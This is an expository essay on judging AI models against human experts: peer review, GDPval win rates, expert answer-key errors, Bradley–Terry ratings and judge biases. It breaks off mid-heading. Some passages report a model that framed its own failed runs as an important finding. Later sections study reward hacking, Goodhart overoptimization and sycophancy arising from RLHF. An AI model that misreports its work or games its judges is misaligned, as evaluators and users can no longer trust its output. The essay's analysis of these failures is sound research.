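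The evaluation was not effectively blinded either. The questionnaire labelled the models' reviews "AI Reviewer 1" and so on, and their quotations and fixed headings would have identified them even without the labels. Scientists who distrusted AI could have marked these reviews harshly, and those impressed by the format could have marked them generously.

### Could a correct criticism count as wrong?

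The scientists were instructed to mark a criticism "Not Correct" if they had even slight doubt, or if any part of its main point was wrong or unclear, so a sound but badly worded objection could fail. They had no training session in which to settle how strictly to apply the rule.

To measure agreement, Kim and colleagues had a second scientist rate 27 of the papers, which gave 908 criticisms with two ratings. The two scientists agreed about correctness 85.8% of the time. But scientists marked almost nine criticisms in ten as correct, so two people rating at random in those proportions would also agree often. *Cohen's kappa* allows for this:

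$$\kappa = \frac{A - C}{1 - C},$$

where $A$ is the observed agreement and $C$ the agreement expected by chance. Two raters who each mark 89% of criticisms as correct will agree by chance about 80% of the time ($0.89^2 + 0.11^2$). Agreement of 85.8% is not far above that, and kappa is only 0.28 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Kim and colleagues prefer another statistic, Gwet's AC1, which estimates chance agreement differently. It puts chance agreement at about 20% here and comes out at 0.82. By the usual labels, the same ratings show "fair" agreement on one measure and "almost perfect" agreement on the other.

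The published figures allow an estimate of how far to trust a verdict of "Not Correct". If each scientist rejects 11% of criticisms and the two disagree on 14.2%, they agree in rejecting about 4%. So when one scientist marked a criticism as incorrect, the other agreed only about a third of the time. The same calculation gives agreement of about one in five for criticisms by humans and about half for those by AI models.

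Many of these rejections were therefore one person's opinion. But both scientists rejected about 7% of the AI criticisms, compared with 2% of the human ones, so the models' extra errors look real unless the raters shared a prejudice against AI. The evidence for the models' advantage is weaker, because that advantage came mainly from significance, where the two raters chose the same level only 59.9% of the time.

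The scientists' comments show that a panel can be trusted most when anyone can check the errors it reports. The raters noted 37 cases in which a model criticized a paper for omitting something it contained. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 objected that a study of air pollution had not corrected a known bias, and the expert pointed to the lines that described the correction.

The most common complaint, with 54 comments, was that the models did not know a field's norms. GPT-5.2 criticised a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the detail was missing but called the criticism irrelevant, because the laboratory keeps such material internal. The expert may well be right, but a panel would react the same way to a reviewer whose judgment was better than the field's. Psychologists long accepted samples too small to detect the effects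 they were studying. A referee who objected would have been right but would have seemed ignorant of the field's norms.

Using the human reports as an answer key would have been worse, because it would have meant counting as mistakes the roughly 26% of the models' criticisms that matched nothing in any human report. The scientists judged 81.8% of those criticisms correct, nearly the same share as for the criticisms that did match.

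### When two committees judge the same papers

Peer review also offers a rare chance to compare how two whole panels judge the same work. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, sent about a tenth of its submissions to two independent committees. Kim and colleagues recount that one committee rejected about half the papers the other accepted (49.5% in 2014 and 50.6% in 2021). The committees reached opposite decisions on 26% of all the papers they both reviewed in 2014 and 23% in 2021.

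The two sets of figures are consistent because most submissions are rejected. They imply that each committee accepted about a quarter of the papers. If the committees had chosen that quarter at random, each would have rejected about three quarters of the papers the other accepted. Their actual agreement was about a third of the way from chance to perfect, with a kappa of roughly 0.33 to 0.35. This is slightly higher than the kappa for the scientists who rated whether individual criticisms were correct.

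This limits what a model's agreement with a panel's decisions can show. A model that picked only half the papers one committee accepted would look mediocre, but the other committee of experts did no better. Reviewers probably disagree partly because they look at different things. In the *Nature* reports, only 25.8% of one referee's criticisms also appeared in a second referee's report on the same paper.

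### Work graded to an employer's standard

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, judges a model's work by whether the group would accept it from an employee, not by direct comparison. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes how the group takes tasks its staff do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects, and grades the results against rubrics with the requirements it would set for a person. A score of 100% means that Epoch could hand the task over. In October, the two best models averaged 65%, and every piece of work would have needed revision or been rejected.

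A rubric can reveal failures that an evaluator would miss on a quick read. In a pilot experiment, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of its runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing, and someone who read only the write-up might have found that interesting.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports the results of the November round, which covered six models. When their work was graded by hand, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for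 their first attempt, and they had trouble picking out the key findings.

These grades are good evidence that the models fell short of Epoch's staff on these tasks. They could not have shown a model surpassing the staff, because the top grade is for work the group would accept from an employee. Epoch also removes tasks that models have mastered, such as a basic chart-making task it dropped because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. The result "none on any task" therefore excludes at least one task a model can already do.

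### Expert preferences as the correct answer

Judging research plans is harder still, because experts disagree so much about them. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether models could tell which of two proposals for AI safety research an experienced researcher would prefer. They wrote that they had to use human judgment as ground truth for tasks this hard to verify, but building that standard showed how little the experts initially agreed.

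Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals answering 45 research questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers assigned to each question. The four then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues compared each researcher's preferences with those of the two researchers in the other pair, who had not taken part in that researcher's discussion.

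Before the discussions, a researcher's preference matched the others' 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. After the discussions, overall agreement was 49%, but it rose to 68% among the revised preferences in which researchers expressed strong confidence. Of the disagreements, 17% came from one researcher misreading the proposal. Careful reading would not remove the 23% that came from different expectations about what would work, or the 21% that came from different views of how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility.

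For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept the 92 pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart with strong confidence. They estimate that other researchers would agree with the preferred proposal 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, chose that proposal in 60% of pairs. The others scored as low as about 41%, and with so few pairs, nearly all were statistically indistinguishable from guessing. *GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE* reports a November rerun by Sarah Wang, in which two newer models scored near chance and one scored below it.

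A model with better judgment than the researchers could score near 50% only if the researchers shared many of the same mistakes. Random errors in the key would not lower its score that far. If researchers agree 77% of the time and err independently, each is right about 87% of the time, by the formula given earlier for two judges, so a perfect model would match about 87% of their answers. For a perfect model to score 50%, half the answers would have to be wrong, and the researchers would have to agree on most of the wrong ones. This could happen if a young field shares a mistaken outlook, but that is a lot to assume.

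The models' behaviour suggests more ordinary explanations. Swapping the order of the two proposals shifted their stated preferences by up to 25 percentage points, and a better judge's preferences would not depend on the order. Models also did worse when both proposals answered the same question. Under the rubric, judges were not supposed to focus on how well a proposal answered its question, but the models often did. When Baig and colleagues removed the question, accuracy on the 18 same-question pairs rose by 17 points.

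A model that guesses at random will average 50%. To score reliably below that, a model has to detect a real feature of the proposals and weigh it the opposite way from the researchers. It might be rewarding a feature that the researchers ignore, and the score is the same whether they are right or wrong to ignore it. TasteVal does not depend on experts' preferences in this way because it measures research judgment by results.

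The researchers may also have had too little time. A commenter on the LessWrong post about *TASTE* calculated that they spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, which matches the published schedule of 90 minutes of reading and 60 of discussion for 15 proposals. An expert with a day to study a proposal might reach a different view, and the filtering can't correct for that. The filtering also removes the contested cases, where unusually good judgment would be most valuable.

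### Errors in expert-written exams

Experts write the answer keys for exams, and audits keep finding mistakes in them, even though exam questions have definite answers and so seem to avoid the problem of taste. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) re-examined questions from a widely used test of academic knowledge. They estimated that about 6.5% contained errors, and they found errors in 57% of the virology questions they checked.

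Humanity's Last Exam, released in 2025, was meant to be much harder. Subject experts around the world contributed its 2,500 questions. FutureHouse, a research laboratory, used an AI search agent to check the chemistry and biology answers against the scientific literature, and human experts then checked a sample. In *About 30% of Humanity's Last Exam chemistry/biology answers are likely wrong* (2025), it reported that published evidence directly contradicted 29% of the answers to text-only questions. One question asked for the rarest noble gas on Earth in 2002, and the listed answer was oganesson. Physicists have made only a handful of oganesson atoms, which lasted about a thousandth of a second or less, and chemists expect that the element would not be a gas.

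The exam accepted only questions that the leading models of the time got wrong, which helps to explain the errors. Suppose that 5% of submitted questions have a wrong answer in the key and that the models can answer 80% of the rest. Selection removes four fifths of the sound questions but keeps almost all the faulty ones, because a model that answers a faulty question correctly is marked wrong. Faulty questions then make up about 21% of the exam. Reviewers were a weak safeguard because they did not have to fully verify an answer if that would take more than five minutes.

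The exam's organisers ran their own expert review of the biology, chemistry and health questions and estimated that about 18% had problems. *HLE-Verified* (2026), a later revision by another team, checked the whole exam, repaired the questions it could and marked 689 of the 2,500 as uncertain. Models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the revised version, so the old key had counted some of their right answers as wrong. Audits like these find errors that other experts or the literature can expose, but they probably miss mistakes that the whole field shares.

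### Diagnosis and the choice of opponent

Even with a reliable answer key, a claim that a model surpasses experts depends on which experts took the test. Microsoft released *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori and colleagues) in June 2025, and a peer-reviewed version followed in October 2026. The study tested an AI system on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The system started with a brief description of the patient, then asked questions and ordered tests until it gave a diagnosis. An AI grader compared that diagnosis with the published one. In the 2025 version, the system was right in up to 85.5% of cases, while 21 practising doctors from the United States and Britain averaged 20% on a set of recent cases.

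The published diagnoses often rested on laboratory or tissue findings, and none came from the doctors in the comparison. The system could therefore score higher than the doctors without persuading them that it was right. The gap is also too large to be explained by a few errors in the answer key or the grading.

The objections from medicine are about the comparison. The doctors were generalists, mostly in primary care, and the journal publishes these cases because they are puzzling. In practice, a family doctor would refer such a patient to a specialist. The doctors also had to work without colleagues, search engines or reference books, which they would normally have for a case this hard. Since every patient in the set had a serious or unusual illness, the study could not measure how often the system would suspect a rare disease in someone with a common one, a mistake that leads to needless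 tests and treatment.

The results support only the claim that the system outperformed the average unaided generalist on unusually hard cases. Microsoft's researchers point out that no single doctor can master every specialty in the set, but hospitals send heart cases to cardiologists and neurological cases to neurologists. Comparing the system with specialists assigned this way would come much closer to Cunningham's most demanding benchmark, the best expert on each question, but the study did not do this.

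## Blind comparisons of a model's work with an expert's

Without an answer key, researchers can use a blind paired comparison, in which a model and an expert do the same task and a judge picks the better of the two unlabelled pieces or declares a tie. Choosing between two reports is easier than deciding whether one of them deserves a 6 or a 7, and a strict judge and a lenient one can make the same choice even if they would give different marks.

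The win rate depends on what the researchers do with ties. Suppose that in 100 comparisons a model wins 40, ties 15 and loses 45.

| Treatment of ties | Model's win rate |
|---|---|
| Count them as losses | 40% |
| Leave them out | 47% |
| Give each side half a point | 47.5% |
| Count them as wins | 55% |

Counting ties as wins can put the model above 50% even when the expert won more often. OpenAI counts ties as successes in its headline figures for GDPval. *EGTR-Review* (2026), which tests software that writes peer reviews, gives half a point for a tie.

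### Turning verdicts into ratings

To place many competitors on one scale, researchers often use the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each competitor a positive number, its strength $s$, and assumes that the odds of A beating B equal the ratio of their strengths:

$$\frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \frac{s_A}{s_B}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{s_A}{s_A + s_B}.$$

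If A is three times as strong as B, the odds are 3 to 1, so A wins 75% of the time. A computer finds the strengths that make a given set of verdicts most probable. These strengths also rank competitors who were never compared directly, as long as a chain of shared opponents connects them.

Elo ratings, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess, express the same idea in differences instead of ratios. In the version most common today, a competitor's rating is $R = 400 \log_{10} s$ plus a constant. Substituting this into the Bradley–Terry formula gives

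$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_B - R_A)/400}}.$$

A competitor ten times as strong as another is rated 400 points higher, and odds of 3 to 1 correspond to a lead of 191 points. Chess organisations update a player's rating after each game by adding $K(S - E)$, where $S$ is the player's score, $E$ is the score the formula predicted and $K$ sets the size of the change. With $K = 20$, a player with an expected score of 0.75 gains 5 points for a win and drops 15 for a loss. Her rating settles when her results match the predictions.

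The rules of chess decide who won a game, but when a person judges whose work is better, the ratings also depend on how accurate that person is. Random mistakes by the judge pull the ratings of the model and the expert closer together, just as they shrink a lead in win rate.

### Beating the typical expert and beating the best

The Bradley–Terry model shows how little a win against typical experts can imply about the best ones. Suppose a model beats the average expert 75% of the time, and the top expert in the field beats that same average expert 85% of the time. Set the average expert's strength at 1. The model's strength is then 3 (75 to 25) and the top expert's is about 5.67 (85 to 15), so the model's chance of beating the top expert is

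$$\frac{3}{3 + 5.67} \approx 0.35.$$

In Elo terms, the model is 191 points above the average expert and the top expert is 301 points above, so the model is 110 points behind the top expert. A journalist could truthfully report that the model beats experts three times out of four, even though it would lose to the best of them about two times out of three.

The 35% is a prediction that assumes a single number fully describes each competitor. If the model and the top expert each produced work of constant quality, the same two win rates would mean that the top expert won every time. A brilliant but erratic expert could do worse than predicted, and might even lose most of her comparisons with a steady model. Only a direct comparison of the model's work with the top expert's can show how often each wins.

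Beating the best of several experts on each task is harder still. In an extension of Bradley–Terry, each piece's chance of being the best of the group is proportional to its maker's strength. A model that beats each of three equally good experts 75% of the time has a strength of 3 to each expert's 1, so it produces the best of the four pieces only half the time ($3/(3+1+1+1) = 0.5$). In the study by Kim and colleagues, GPT-5.2 scored 48.6% against the best human review of each paper, so it may beat the typical referee far more often.

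### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) applies paired comparison to ordinary professional work. OpenAI recruited professionals in 44 occupations, from nursing to property sales, who had an average of 14 years' experience. Each wrote tasks based on their own work. A task consists of a request, usually some reference files, and a finished product such as a spreadsheet, a legal memo or a slide deck. The full set has 1,320 tasks, which take an expert about seven hours each on average. OpenAI released 220 of them, five per occupation.

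Other professionals from the same occupation saw the request and the files, then ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Each model did each of the 220 tasks three times, and three people graded each attempt, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model.

In the first results, graders rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the expert's in 47.6% of comparisons and preferred the expert's work in the other 52.4%. In an analysis of costs, Patwardhan and colleagues report win rates of 39.0% for GPT-5 and 12.5% for the older GPT-4o. These rates count only work that graders rated better than the expert's, so they aren't directly comparable with the 47.6%, which includes ties.

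Ties also affect the figures for agreement. Patwardhan and colleagues score each verdict as 1 for the model, 0 for the expert or 0.5 for a tie, and define the agreement between two graders as

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|,$$

averaged over all pairs of grades. One grader who says "win" and another who says "tie" therefore count as half in agreement. On this measure human graders agreed 70.8% of the time, which need not mean that they gave the same verdict that often. For example, they would reach 70.8% by giving identical verdicts on 60% of the work, differing by one step on 21.6% and contradicting each other on the rest. Two graders who chose among win, tie and loss at random would score about 56%. The earlier estimate that GDPval's graders are right 82% of the time used a formula for judges who may not declare ties, so it is only approximate.

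Agreement was highest for the weakest models, and Patwardhan and colleagues explain that graders can more easily tell these models' work from an expert's. Chance also produces more agreement when experts win most comparisons. If experts win seven comparisons in eight, two graders voting at random in those proportions will agree 78% of the time.

Some features of the comparison favour the experts and others favour the models. The person who wrote each request also supplied the human answer, and presumably knew better than any model what was wanted. But the requests were unusually complete. When the researchers cut them to 42% of their length on average, leaving out where to find data or how to approach the problem, GPT-5 did worse. Models also won most often on tasks that take an expert under two hours. Each task had one expert, drawn from a pool of experienced professionals, so the results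 compare models with a typical member of that pool and provide little evidence of how they compare with its best members.

Two models with the same win rate could differ greatly in how much damage their losses would do, because a win rate doesn't measure how badly a model loses. Patwardhan and colleagues asked other professionals to rate GPT-5's losing work. They most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", with about 3% rated "catastrophic", a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. In another 23%, the second professional disagreed with the original grader and thought the model's work was better.

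### Later results and AI graders

GDPval scores rose quickly. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5, 83.0% for GPT-5.4, 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the latest figures OpenAI has highlighted, because the results tables in its September 2026 launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, include several other tests of professional work but not GDPval.

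A model could win or tie 84.9% of comparisons and still not be good enough for employers to give it the work, because a grader may prefer the better of two unusable reports. Hong found that even newer models did not meet Epoch AI's employee standard on any task. But Epoch's tasks come from a single research group and differ from GDPval's in ways that may explain part of the gap between the two results.

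Human grading is expensive and takes more than an hour per comparison, so OpenAI also built an automated grader from GPT-5. It agreed with people 65.7% of the time, about five percentage points less often than people agreed with each other, with ties again counted as half. The gap was wider on work by OpenAI's own stronger models, where a bias would matter most for the company's results. Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend human experts.

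Outside researchers have reused the tasks with AI graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (Zeinali, Saad-Falcon and colleagues, 2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare models' work with experts' on the 220 public tasks, counting ties as successes. In a check against human experts, the grader's judgments matched theirs on 23 of 32 comparisons (71.9%). With a sample that small, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 84%.

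Zeinali and colleagues also compared models' work with that of experts who had AI assistance. The Chinese model GLM 5.2 matched or exceeded the assisted experts only about half as often as it did the unaided ones. The comparison with unaided experts is the right one for judging whether a model outperforms a person working alone. But many professionals now work with AI, and an employer who already gives staff these tools needs the comparison with assisted experts.

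### Does a win rate have an upper limit?

Patwardhan and colleagues list the lack of an "upper limit" as one of GDPval's advantages. They say that once models beat the experts, a stronger model can replace the experts as the baseline and the comparisons can continue. Ratings calculated this way have no maximum, and would rise by 191 points with each new model that won 75% of its comparisons with the previous one.

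If judges are right 82% of the time, a model that is always better than a fixed opponent will still win only 82% of comparisons, which equals a lead of about 263 Elo points. Counting ties as wins can raise this limit somewhat. GPT-5.5's 84.9% may therefore be close to the highest score that even a perfect model could get from graders as unreliable as GDPval's first ones.

A stronger baseline lets the win rate rise again, but it does not improve the judges. Suppose two models produce tax advice too advanced for any available accountant to assess. If the accountants guess, each model wins half the time and the rating formula scores them equally, even if one is much better. If the accountants choose the more polished document, ratings can keep rising after the advice stops improving. When a model replaces the experts as the baseline, judges also stop comparing new work with human work, so a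 claim about how far the newest model is above human experts depends on every comparison linking that model back to them.

### Paid reviewers against Claude

King and Worthington (2026) report a far more lopsided result in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*. Their human reviews came from rapidPeer, a Harvard service that pays academics at other institutions to comment on drafts before journal submission. Specialists choose the reviewers, who must read the whole paper, write at least a page and a half, and focus on helping the author. In a survey, 65 of 74 authors rated the review they received as high or very high quality.

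The study used all 124 eligible manuscripts submitted from 2019 to 2026. Ten had two reviews and the rest had one, for a total of 134. Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed each manuscript twice. In the "matched" condition, it had the same instructions as the human reviewers and no tools. In the "tuned" condition, it had instructions written for an AI and could search the web, which it did about 12 times per review.

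GPT-5.5, from a different developer, judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if it was preferred both times. Under this rule, a judge that always picked the first review would produce no winners, and one that chose at random would leave about half the pairs undecided. EconoTimes' *Harvard Study Finds AI Reviews Beat Experts in 132 Decided Comparisons* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 preferred the tuned AI review in 132 pairs, changed its choice with the order in two, and never preferred the human review both times. One chart in the working paper appears to show 134 wins out of 134 instead, but the discrepancy makes little practical difference.

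GPT-5.5 made the overall ranking without seeing the manuscripts. A judge without the manuscript can assess how thorough and clear a review is, but often can't tell whether the flaw it describes is really in the paper. In a later check reported in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026), GPT-5.5 had the full manuscript and still preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs.

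Three former editors of leading journals also judged ten randomly chosen pairs each, and they picked the AI review in 26 of 30 judgments. They had not read the manuscripts either. Turner (2026) notes in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews* that the editors did not know one review in each pair came from an AI, so open prejudice for or against AI cannot easily explain their choices. If the 30 judgments were independent, the true rate of picking the AI review could plausibly lie between about 70% and 95%. The real uncertainty is larger because the judgments came from only three people.

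The AI judge and the editors agree about the winner, but their verdicts imply different results against the best reviewers. An exceptional reviewer might beat a typical one 85% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, a model that wins 26 of 30 comparisons against typical reviewers would beat this exceptional reviewer about 53% of the time, while a model that wins 99 of 100 would beat her about 95% of the time. The title's "at their best" refers to reviewers working under good conditions, and the study did not pick out the best reviewers.

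The evidence on accuracy is more persuasive. King and Worthington checked claims in the reviews against the manuscripts and counted a claim as wrong when the manuscript contradicted it. EconoTimes reports that 57 of 1,039 assessments of the AI's claims (5.5%) found the claim wrong, against 152 of 956 for the human reviewers (15.9%). These figures come from the matched reviews, in which the AI had no web access. Claims that the manuscript could neither confirm nor refute did not count as errors, so neither side was penalized for vague claims or claims about matters outside the manuscript. Even so, this result depends much less on taste than a preference does.

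Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, finds the near-perfect win rate suspicious. He objects that the sample contained little qualitative research, that an AI generated the criteria for comparing reviews, and that the editors may have worked outside the papers' fields. The objection about criteria applies mainly to the separate rankings for areas such as methods or framing. His suspicion of the win rate deserves more weight, because a judge who made random mistakes on even one pair in twenty would almost never choose the same side 132 times in a row. Either the AI reviews were so much better that mistakes were rare, or GPT-5.5 was responding to some feature that nearly all the AI reviews share and the human reviews lack. Showing GPT-5.5 each pair in both orders does not help distinguish these explanations.

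King and Worthington tested whether length and style explained the AI's advantage. Turner reports that the advantage remained when they compared only reviews of similar length, and when they rewrote the human reviews in an AI's style. These results and the editors' choices make it less likely that surface features explain the advantage.

The study does not show whether the AI reviews lead to better papers, because King and Worthington did not track how authors revised their manuscripts or whether journals accepted them. They also did not test whether the reviews would help editors decide what to publish, and they say that more evidence is needed before extending the result beyond rapidPeer and the social sciences. Two other studies from 2026 that they cite had conflicting results. In one, human reviewers of 119 *BMJ Open* articles raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. In the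 other, which covered 40 manuscripts at a cardiology journal, two editors who did not know which reviews came from AI rated the AI reviews higher on five of seven criteria.

### Length, formatting and order

Length can influence judges even when the extra words carry no information. In a randomised trial at the 2022 NeurIPS conference, researchers padded ten peer reviews from 200 to 300 words to between 600 and 850 by repeating instructions and copying text from the paper's abstract. People gave the padded reviews higher scores for quality, the researchers reported at the Peer Review Congress.

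Models tend to write more than people do. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), a GPT model's reviews raised a median of 36 concerns, compared with 11 for human reviews. The model's reviews also covered more of the concerns that human reviewers had raised, but most of that advantage disappeared once the researchers controlled for length.

The simplest correction compares only pairs of similar length, though this leaves out most of the pairs if one side nearly always writes more. Another adds length to the Bradley–Terry model:

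$$\ln \frac{P(A \text{ beats } B)}{P(B \text{ beats } A)} = \ln s_A - \ln s_B + \beta\,(L_A - L_B),$$

where $L$ is the length of each piece and $\beta$ measures how much extra length helps. The estimated strengths then describe how the two would compare if they wrote equally long pieces.

Both corrections can remove real quality along with the bias. A review may be longer because it identifies three more genuine errors, which an author would want to know about. The padding experiment avoids this problem because the researchers knew the added text was useless. Without such an experiment, an analyst has to decide how much of the effect of length to treat as bias.

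Formatting raises the same question. More than half of the PDFs that GPT-5 produced for GDPval contained stray black squares. Patwardhan and colleagues instructed the model to convert its documents to images and inspect them before submitting. The squares disappeared, serious formatting errors in PowerPoint files fell from 86% to 64%, and the win rate rose by five percentage points. The instruction gave GPT-5 no new information about law or accounting, but a client would object to black squares in a report, so the graders had good reason to penalize them. Correcting the results for formatting is easier to justify when attractive formatting makes a judge overlook a wrong figure.

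Most studies randomise the order in which the two pieces appear. In *ProReviewer* (2026), for instance, a coin flip decided which of two reviews appeared first. Randomising stops a preference for the first position from favouring the model or the expert, but it doesn't remove the errors that the preference causes. If a judge picks the first piece without much thought in 20% of pairs and judges the rest perfectly, a model that is better every time will win only 90% of pairs. Showing each pair in both orders, as King and Worthington did, reveals which verdicts depended on position. This works well with an AI judge, which can assess the second order without remembering the first, but an expert who has just spent an hour on a pair can't judge it afresh.

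### Knowing or guessing that the author is an AI

Knowing who wrote a piece can change how people rate it. In a 2024 study in *Nature Medicine*, Reis, Reis and Kunde gave members of the public identical medical advice with different labels. People considered the advice less reliable and less empathetic when it was labelled as involving AI. In *Human favoritism, not AI aversion* (2023), Zhang and Gosline found that people thought more highly of advertising and campaign messages when they learned that a human expert had written them, while learning that an AI had written them made little difference. Labelling put the AI at a relative disadvantage in both studies, but neither tested experts judging work in their own field.

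Graders can sometimes tell who produced a piece of work even when it is unlabeled. Patwardhan and colleagues cleaned the file names but did not change the work's style or content, and they acknowledge that graders may have guessed which model produced it. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Rewriting everything in one style would hide more of these clues, but it could also add errors or remove some of the qualities that made one piece better than another.

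Researchers can check whether blinding worked by asking judges, after each verdict, which piece they think came from the AI. If the judges guess right about half the time, they probably could not tell the pieces apart. If they do much better, the researchers can compare the verdicts of judges who guessed right and wrong. A difference might reflect prejudice, but it might also arise because the model's best work is its easiest to recognise.

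## Models trained to please their judges

A judge's weakness for length or polish probably helps the model more than the expert, because developers train models to win judges' approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's answers, and developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict those verdicts. They then adjust the first model so that its answers earn higher predicted scores. An AI grader can also supply the verdicts. Either way, training reinforces whatever raises the score, whether or not it improves the work. It makes the mistakes that judges notice rarer but doesn't discourage the ones they overlook.

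### How much of a higher score is quality

Suppose a judge's score $S$ is the sum of the work's true quality $Q$ and its appeal $A$, which covers everything that sways the judge without making the work better. Let quality and appeal be independent and normally distributed, and measure all three from their averages. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive the expected quality of a piece of work that scores $s$:

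$$E[Q \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q)}{\operatorname{Var}(Q) + \operatorname{Var}(A)}.$$

If quality and appeal vary equally, appeal accounts for half of any apparent gain, so work that scores 4 points above average is, on average, 2 points better and 2 points more appealing. If the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of quality, its variance is four times as large, and only a fifth of the gain comes from quality.

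Now let both standard deviations be one point, and suppose a developer generates 100 answers and keeps the one the judge scores highest. That answer will score about 3.5 points above the model's average but be only 1.8 points better. An expert's answer that is 2.5 points better than the model's average, with ordinary appeal, would score a point less than the chosen answer despite being the better of the two. (Experts have also learned to please clients and employers, so the real imbalance may be smaller.)

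Training is more complicated than picking one answer from a batch, but it favors the same kind of answer. The table shows the effect of stronger selection. In the last column, one answer in a thousand also contains a trick that adds 20 points of appeal but is unrelated to quality.

| Answers to choose from | Score gained | Quality gained | Quality gained if a rare trick exists |
|---|---|---|---|
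| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.6 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 1.0 |

Selecting from larger batches keeps improving the work if no answers use the trick, and the judge's score is then always twice the real gain. If the trick is possible, quality rises at first but falls once batches are large enough that they usually contain a trick answer, which the judge picks.

The difference is how often extreme errors occur. According to *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, if a judge's errors are independent of quality, a developer can select for high scores as strongly as she likes when very large errors are rare enough, but should hold back when they are more common, or "heavy-tailed". *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) proves a version of the first case. If the chance of a large error shrinks faster than any exponential, and quality has no upper limit, then the expected quality of work scoring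 above a cutoff grows without limit as the cutoff rises.

Gao and colleagues tested selection with a large reward model standing in for ground truth. Smaller reward models learned from its verdicts, and the researchers then selected answers by the smaller models' scores. The true score first rose and then fell. When they picked the best of $n$ answers, it followed the curve

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d),$$

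where $d$ measures how far selection has moved the answers from the original model's, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the reward model. The true score peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$. Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors could not have produced the fall, so at least one of those assumptions must have failed. Larger reward models led to better true scores. Surprisingly, when the researchers trained a larger model against the same reward model, it exploited the flaws about as much as a smaller one did.

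Appeal and quality may also be correlated. If their covariance is $C$, the share of the gain that is quality becomes

$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Q) + C}{\operatorname{Var}(Q) + \operatorname{Var}(A) + 2C}.$$

Clear writing often comes from clear thinking, which makes $C$ positive. With equal variances, quality still accounts for half of each extra point of score, but choosing the best of 100 answers raises quality more than it would if $C$ were zero. A negative $C$ is more worrying. For example, an honest forecast with wide margins of error may please a client less than a confident one. If the standard deviation of appeal is twice that of quality and their correlation is −0.6, each extra point of score lowers expected quality by about 0.08 points, so selecting for approval makes the work worse.

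Checking the work helps judges because it reduces the variance of appeal. If checking cuts the standard deviation of appeal from one point to half a point, quality accounts for 80% of the gain.

### Agreement as a way to please

Researchers call it *sycophancy* when a model affirms a user's view despite the facts. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites a finding by Sharma and colleagues that human raters were more likely to prefer answers that matched the user's beliefs. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become too flattering. According to *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026), sycophancy often increases during preference training, the stage meant to make models behave better.

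Perfectly accurate judges would not fully prevent this. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, show that training can spread a trait nobody rewards if it tends to occur in answers that earn rewards. They measure the effect with an equation from evolutionary biology. For a trait visible in the answers themselves, the change in its average level after one training step is

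$$\Delta T = \operatorname{Cov}(\omega, s),$$

where $s$ is how strongly an answer shows the trait and $\omega$ is the factor by which the step changes that answer's probability.

In one experiment, a small model solved multiple-choice arithmetic problems that came with a suggested answer from "another person", and only correct answers earned a reward. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, deferring was an easy way to answer correctly, and the model went on to follow almost every wrong suggestion in a later test. An expert who mentions her own opinion when she asks a model for a second one could get the same deference and mistake it for independent support.

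### Approval without correctness

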